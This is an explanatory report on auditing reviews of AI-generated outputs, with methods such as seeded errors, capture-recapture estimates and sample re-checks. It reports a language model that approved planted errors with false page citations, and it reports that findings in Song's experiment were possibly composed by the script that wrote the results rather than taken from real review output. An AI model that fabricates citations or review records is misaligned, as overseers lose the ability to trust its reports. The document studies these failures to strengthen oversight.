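The PCAOB's alert says auditors should first assess whether a review could catch the errors that matter if done as intended. In its example, branch managers compare expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, and investigate differences above a set threshold. If the threshold is too high, even a conscientious manager will miss serious errors. The auditor then repeats the analysis for selected reviews, using the manager's information, and compares the results.

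In the *Harlow* example, Model B's review fails at the first step because the model had no access to case law. An auditor can repeat Lopez's check from the stored opinion, but should write down their own finding before reading hers, to avoid anchoring on it.

A detailed record still needs this test. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from ten sources and had a language model review it. They swapped some rows and columns, which left 40 cells wrong. The model passed all 40 as correct and cited page numbers for them. It also passed three of four unrelated passages the researchers had inserted, and gave false page references for two of those. The record would look well supported to anyone who didn't open the cited pages.

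### Song's audit of 900 review sessions

Song audited the records of his own experiment before analysing them, and found gaps that an ordinary office log could also have.

In one run of 30 self-review sessions, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The script may have contained copies of genuine model output, or whoever or whatever wrote it may have composed the findings at the same time. Song couldn't tell which, so he excluded the run. Excluding it reduced fresh-session review's F1 advantage over self-review from 4.1 points (p = 0.021 before correction for multiple comparisons) to 1.5 points (p = 0.26).

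The result files alone would not have exposed this problem. Software should therefore save a reviewer's raw response before any other program processes it, and keep the scripts that handle it afterwards.

Another 14 sessions had failed. Five timed out or crashed and nine returned unreadable output, but the original scoring counted them all as reviews with no findings. Eight of the 14 were in one condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the original request, and counting them this way lowered its F1 from 27.0% to 24.6%. In an office, the same mistake can let unchecked work through, so a log needs to record separately whether each review finished. A reviewer that fails in 8 of 90 attempts, as this one did, also needs a backup.

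The 360 same-model sessions had no raw output. The session that ran them had transcribed the results into files, and in several runs all 30 files had the same timestamp. A shared timestamp can show when a program wrote the files, but not when each review took place or how long it lasted. Song classifies the same-model records he kept as unverified rather than clean.

Song also had no record of the prompts these sessions received. For the cross-model reviews, he knew which model he requested but not which version the company served. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song doesn't know which directory that was. None of its findings mentioned the list of planted errors, but he can't rule out that it had access to the list. A log should therefore record every file and tool a reviewer could access.

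Song's audit was not independent. Claude Code, which had run the same-model sessions, also wrote the audit scripts. Song finalized the rules for excluding records before the full recalculation, but after partly checking how they would change the cross-model scores. An outside auditor should finalize such rules before seeing how they affect the results.

### Re-checking approved outputs

Re-checking a random sample of approved outputs shows how many errors remain. Suppose an auditor re-checks 60 and finds no error. If a share p of all approved outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be

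(1 − p)^60

If 4.9% of approved outputs were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60 would be 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of approved outputs are wrong. Lijo's rule of thumb gives nearly the same limit, 3 ÷ 60. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 results with no errors. If one of the 60 had been wrong, the limit would have been 7.7%.

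*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for drug trials that record no harm, but warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the auditor's re-check finds only 70% of errors, the limit rises to 7.0%.

The limit applies to the average output. If a quarter of reports contain calculations, a sample of 60 would include about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18% in that group. An auditor who is worried about calculations should sample those reports separately.

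A clean sample also doesn't prove that the checks worked. If the generator is wrong 1% of the time, a sample of 60 unchecked outputs has a 55% chance of containing no errors. According to PCAOB's alert, an auditor of accounts likewise can't infer from the absence of errors that a control works.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a shorter form of the earlier formula for errors that get past a reviewer:

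share of approved outputs that are wrong = p × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose 2% of one firm's outputs are wrong and its reviewer approves every output unread. Recall, the share of errors the reviewer finds, is zero, and 2% of approved outputs are wrong. At a second firm, 10% of outputs are wrong before review, and the reviewer flags 10% of outputs and finds 82% of the errors. The error rate among approved outputs is then 0.10 × 0.18 ÷ 0.90, which is also 2%. Sampling approved outputs can't distinguish the two firms, so the auditor has to measure recall directly.

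### Seeded errors

To measure recall, an auditor can plant known errors in outputs before they reach the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 seeded errors and 9 real ones. If seeded and real errors are equally hard to find, the reviewer found 60% of both, so the number of real errors is about

9 ÷ (12 ÷ 20) = 15

and about 6 remain.

Twenty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's recall, because chance affects how many the reviewer finds. If a reviewer finds 12 of the 20, true recall could be from about 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors between 11 and 25.

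The assumption that seeded and real errors are equally hard to find is a bigger problem. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace the method in software testing to Mills and report an objection by Musa and colleagues that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the reviewer finds 60% of seeded errors but only 30% of real ones, there were 30 real errors, and 21 remain instead of the estimated 6. Tsui's tests of language models showed a similar gap between planted errors and the models' own.

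Auditors can reduce the problem by seeding several kinds of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* includes altered figures, reversed trends and exaggerated claims, such as changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Recall for each kind of error is more useful than one average, because a reviewer who finds every swapped digit may miss every omission. Auditors can also use old drafts with real errors that were found later. Briand and colleagues tested their methods partly on NASA documents whose defects emerged during later development.

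An auditor can expose a reviewer who isn't reading by planting even a few errors in the output. Someone who normally finds 60% of errors would miss all of five planted ones only about 1% of the time, if the misses are independent. The auditor needs a private list of the planted errors and a way to remove them before the output goes out. The errors should also change from one audit to the next, or reviewers will learn what to look for.

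### Comparing what two reviewers find

Biologists estimate an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch carry marks. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), researchers introduced this method to software inspections in 1992. The errors that one reviewer finds serve as the marked animals, and a second reviewer's finds are the second catch. The estimate is

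total errors = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds ÷ finds in common

This method requires no seeded errors, but it fails when the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Song's experiment can test it because he had planted 150 errors. The fresh-session review found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or only about 102.

GPT-5.4 found 35 of the other reviewer's 56 errors, or 62.5%. The formula applies that rate to all errors, but GPT-5.4 found only 29 of the 94 errors the other reviewer missed, or 31%, presumably because those were harder to find. Together, the two reviewers found 85 errors. The formula implies that about 17 remained, but 65 did.

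In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) favour Chapman's version, which corrects for bias in small samples. It also gives about 102 here, because sample size isn't the main problem. Briand and colleagues found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that estimates tended to be too low.

The estimate can still help someone decide whether to order another review. In El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations of code inspections, decisions based on Chapman's version were better than never inspecting a document again. A high estimate is a good reason for another review, but stopping because of a low one is risky. In Song's case, the reviewers had found 57% of the errors, but a manager who wanted them to find 80% would have stopped, because 85 of an estimated 102 is 83%.

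### Review time, edits and rejections

Logs of how people work could help an auditor find reviews done in name only. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people as they used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers. They measured over-reliance by the errors left in the summary and trip plan, and by how much the chatbot worsened the ranking.

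In the trip task, people who over-relied heavily typically pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. Those who over-relied little pasted one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the summary and trip tasks, reading at the start was a sign of low over-reliance.

Time spent was not a reliable sign of care. In the ranking task, nine people who heavily over-relied on the chatbot paused for a long time, then typed and edited questions to it. One said they had disagreed with the chatbot, discussed the reasons with it, and been convinced. A program that measured only time or follow-up questions would have rated these people as careful.

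The study can't support a rule for judging individual reviews. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the three tasks. Liu and colleagues also labelled each segment of activity with the person's score for the whole task, so a pattern doesn't show that the person accepted an error at that moment. They note that time limits, difficulty and motivation could produce the same behaviour, and say they have too little data for a predictive model.

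The signals become less useful still if managers turn them into targets:

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Way to meet a target without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Short review time | The output is simple or the reviewer is an expert | Leave the document open |
| Few edits | The output was right | Reword correct sentences |
| Few rejections | The generator makes few errors | Reject outputs at random |
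| Source not opened | The reviewer used another copy | Open the source and close it again |

A rejection target can do harm by forcing reviewers to reject correct outputs. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers have to reject 10%, they must reject at least 80 correct ones. Similarly, Briand and colleagues warn that when organisations use a minimum number of defects per page to identify poor inspections, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to pass.

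Signals such as review time are safer for choosing which checks to redo than for proving that a check was careful. If someone approved a 40-page report after 20 seconds, the auditor should recheck it, since nobody could have read the report in that time. A recorded time of 40 minutes would prove only that the file was open. The auditor should also choose other reviews at random, so that reviewers can't avoid scrutiny by producing normal-looking logs.

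Reviewers may also tidy up their records once they know which ones an auditor will examine. Whitehouse (2016) reported a PCAOB warning that improperly altering audit files in connection with an inspection breaks its rules and can lead to severe penalties. If the firm stores hashes of its log with an outside service, the auditor should confirm the latest hash before naming the sample.
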